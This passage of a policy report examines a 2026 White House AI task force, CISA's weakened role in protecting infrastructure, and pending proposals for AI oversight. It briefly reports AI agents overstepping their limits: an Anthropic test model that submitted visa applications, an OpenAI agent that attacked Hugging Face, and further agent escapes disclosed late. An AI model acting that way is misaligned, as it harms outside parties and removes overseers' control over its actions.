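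Curi found that Kupor and other officials were very confident in this kind of self-policing. They argued that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional oversight. The argument has some merit, because an executive who misleads a board or its investors about a safety problem can end up in court. But securities law exists to protect investors, so a water utility harmed when another company's model goes wrong would need some other remedy.

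#### Its legal basis

No law or executive order establishing the task force is publicly known. It rests on Trump's announcement and a charter that its members adopted at their first official meeting on 15 October. A President can tell his own officials to work together without a statute, but this arrangement gives the group no known power of its own to make rules or demand information. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing involving AI, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews, leader tells CNBC* (2026).

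The task force is also temporary. The White House said its members had established it for 120 days, which would end around 12 February 2027 if that period began at the first meeting. CISA's duties, by contrast, continue until Congress changes them.

#### What it has done

At the October meeting, the members set up their three committees and commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and control of AI models. Clayton said that Sacks would lead a risk study, which is probably the same project.

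This report could be the closest successor to DHS's 2024 work, since it covers both infrastructure and biology. But outside advisers writing one report in a few months are unlikely to examine AI in each of the 16 sectors, as the sector agencies tried to do. It is also unclear whether the public will see the report.

The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). However, the four leaders warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or inadequate fixes. The task force's first case involved a test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications.

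On 12 November members met again to discuss getting critical industries to report AI-powered attacks. Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) explains why officials want such standards. After an OpenAI agent attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

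Members also discussed options for letting infrastructure companies describe attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, but adopted none of them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies part of that protection, expires on 11 December, about two months before the task force does. Reuters notes that the act also covers some defensive monitoring of computer networks that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. Constantin (2026) argues in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that without the act, company lawyers could in effect veto what security staff share.

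No date for another meeting had been published by mid-November, according to EconoTimes, and the task force is not known to have issued any recommendations since.

### CISA's absence

Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that public discussion of the task force still left out CISA a month after the announcement. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security.

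CISA may still have a role. The task force has published little about its daily work, and CISA officials may attend meetings or advise the infrastructure committee. CISA also has duties under the June order that do not depend on the task force. When Trump signed that order, Andersen said the agency was ready to play a leading role in carrying it out, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Even so, a role that nobody outside government knows about is of limited use for this job, because infrastructure companies have to know whom to tell when something goes wrong. An industry source told Axios in May that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had already made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. The source also said that CISA's employees seemed less able to work with industry or coordinate with other agencies. The task force added another possible contact without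 explaining how it relates to the existing one.

Shortly before Trump created the group, Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers (2026) had asked for the opposite in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*. They called for clear accountability within the federal government and safeguards to protect infrastructure from AI that acts on its own.

### Who is better placed to lead?

Intelligence and technical agencies have information that DHS mostly lacks. The NSA can see what foreign hackers are doing and can judge whether a model's hacking skills are new. Commerce scientists test models directly under agreements with the companies that build them. A White House group that includes the vice president and the Treasury and defense secretaries is also better placed than CISA's acting director to settle disputes between departments.

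Such disputes are likely. Curi describes an administration divided over AI, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of slowing development. Clayton already coordinates many intelligence agencies that do not always agree, which is decent preparation for handling these disputes.

CISA's current weakness is another reason to look elsewhere for the lead agency on AI threats. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes CISA as "in tatters" after losing a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office. Cybersecurity Dive reports that many AI security experts were among those who left.

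The first argument for DHS is that Congress made CISA responsible for coordinating the national effort to protect infrastructure, and no task force can take that duty away. CISA is also the lead agency for eight of the 16 infrastructure sectors and has advisers around the country who know local utilities.

Those contacts would matter if, for example, NSA staff discovered that a new model could break into a control system used to run pumps. They could tell how serious the attack was, and perhaps whether a foreign government was already using it, but they probably wouldn't know which small towns had bought the system or who was in charge of it there. CISA's field staff and the water industry's groups would be much more likely to know, or to find out by the next morning.

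Organizations may also be reluctant to trust the task force. Clayton and Ferguson lead agencies that spy on foreign governments and take companies to court. A hospital that has just made an embarrassing mistake with an AI system might hesitate to describe it to a group in which the head of the Federal Trade Commission handles law enforcement. The task force spent part of its November meeting on how fear of legal trouble discourages reporting. CISA mainly advises industry, so it is easier to report mistakes there.

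The arguments for the two sides are compatible because they are mostly about different jobs. It makes sense for the NSA and Commerce to evaluate models and for CISA to deal with the companies that use them. The weakest part of the current arrangement is therefore the infrastructure committee. Kupor is a former Silicon Valley investor who now runs the government's personnel office, which has no responsibility for power or water. CISA has no announced role alongside him.

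CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) supports this kind of division. CSC 2.0 continues the work of a cybersecurity commission that Congress created. Its top two recommendations were to give the National Cyber Director more authority and to restore CISA's staff and funding. That would put coordination in the White House and leave CISA able to do the practical work. Kupor told Curi that the task force might end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies, which would be less centralized.

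### Proposals to settle the question

#### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI its own sector, with CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. Companies in a recognized sector can get federal help, often for free, including security software, threat intelligence and assistance after an attack.

Jessica Maksimov, who helped write the proposal, told Johnson that CISA was the best choice because it already leads eight sectors and can coordinate across the rest. She also argued that American AI systems are a valuable target for both hacking and physical attacks. Iranian drones had already hit Amazon data centers.

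The case for protecting data centers is strong, whatever the sector is called. But CISA might not be able to take on a large new industry now that its staff is much smaller, unless Congress also gave it more people. Matt Hayden, the former DHS official who predicted a fight over who would lead, pointed out that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status. Commerce and the Treasury have also become more prominent in AI policy under Trump, so both would have reason to object to CISA leading.

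Presidents have set the list of critical infrastructure sectors by directive, so Trump could add AI without waiting for Congress. The review of infrastructure policy he ordered in March 2025 would be a natural time to do so. He is not known to have decided to add it.

#### Requiring DHS to assess AI-enabled terrorism

The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, H.R. 1736, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist groups use generative AI. Representative August Pfluger introduced the bill in February 2025, the month after the revocation. It is not known to have become law.

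The bill would restore DHS's regular duty to study AI threats, this time in a statute that a new President could not revoke. But its scope is narrower than the 2024 CBRN report's. An assessment of terrorist groups could easily miss a lone attacker, a laboratory accident, or a failure of a chemical plant's own AI.

#### Putting a regulator in the Commerce Department

Three larger proposals would give Commerce the leading role on frontier models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator there, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

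The proposals differ in how much they would require of companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

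| Proposal | Who would lead | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector | CISA | Not adopted, as far as is known |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | DHS | Not known to be law |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in Commerce | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in Commerce | Discussion draft |

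Any of the three would settle the question of who reviews models much more firmly than the June order, which Trump or a later President can revoke. A regulator with power to block a release could also act on biological and chemical risks, which the NSA's cyber tests do not measure. But reviewing models is only part of protecting the homeland. A model that passes every federal test can still fail in a particular plant because an engineer connected it to the wrong valve, and CISA and the sector agencies would still have to find problems of that kind.

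Congress has little time left to pass its pending bills before they lapse in January. The Express Tribune reported that Democrats were planning many AI bills for when they take control of Congress, but those bills would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.
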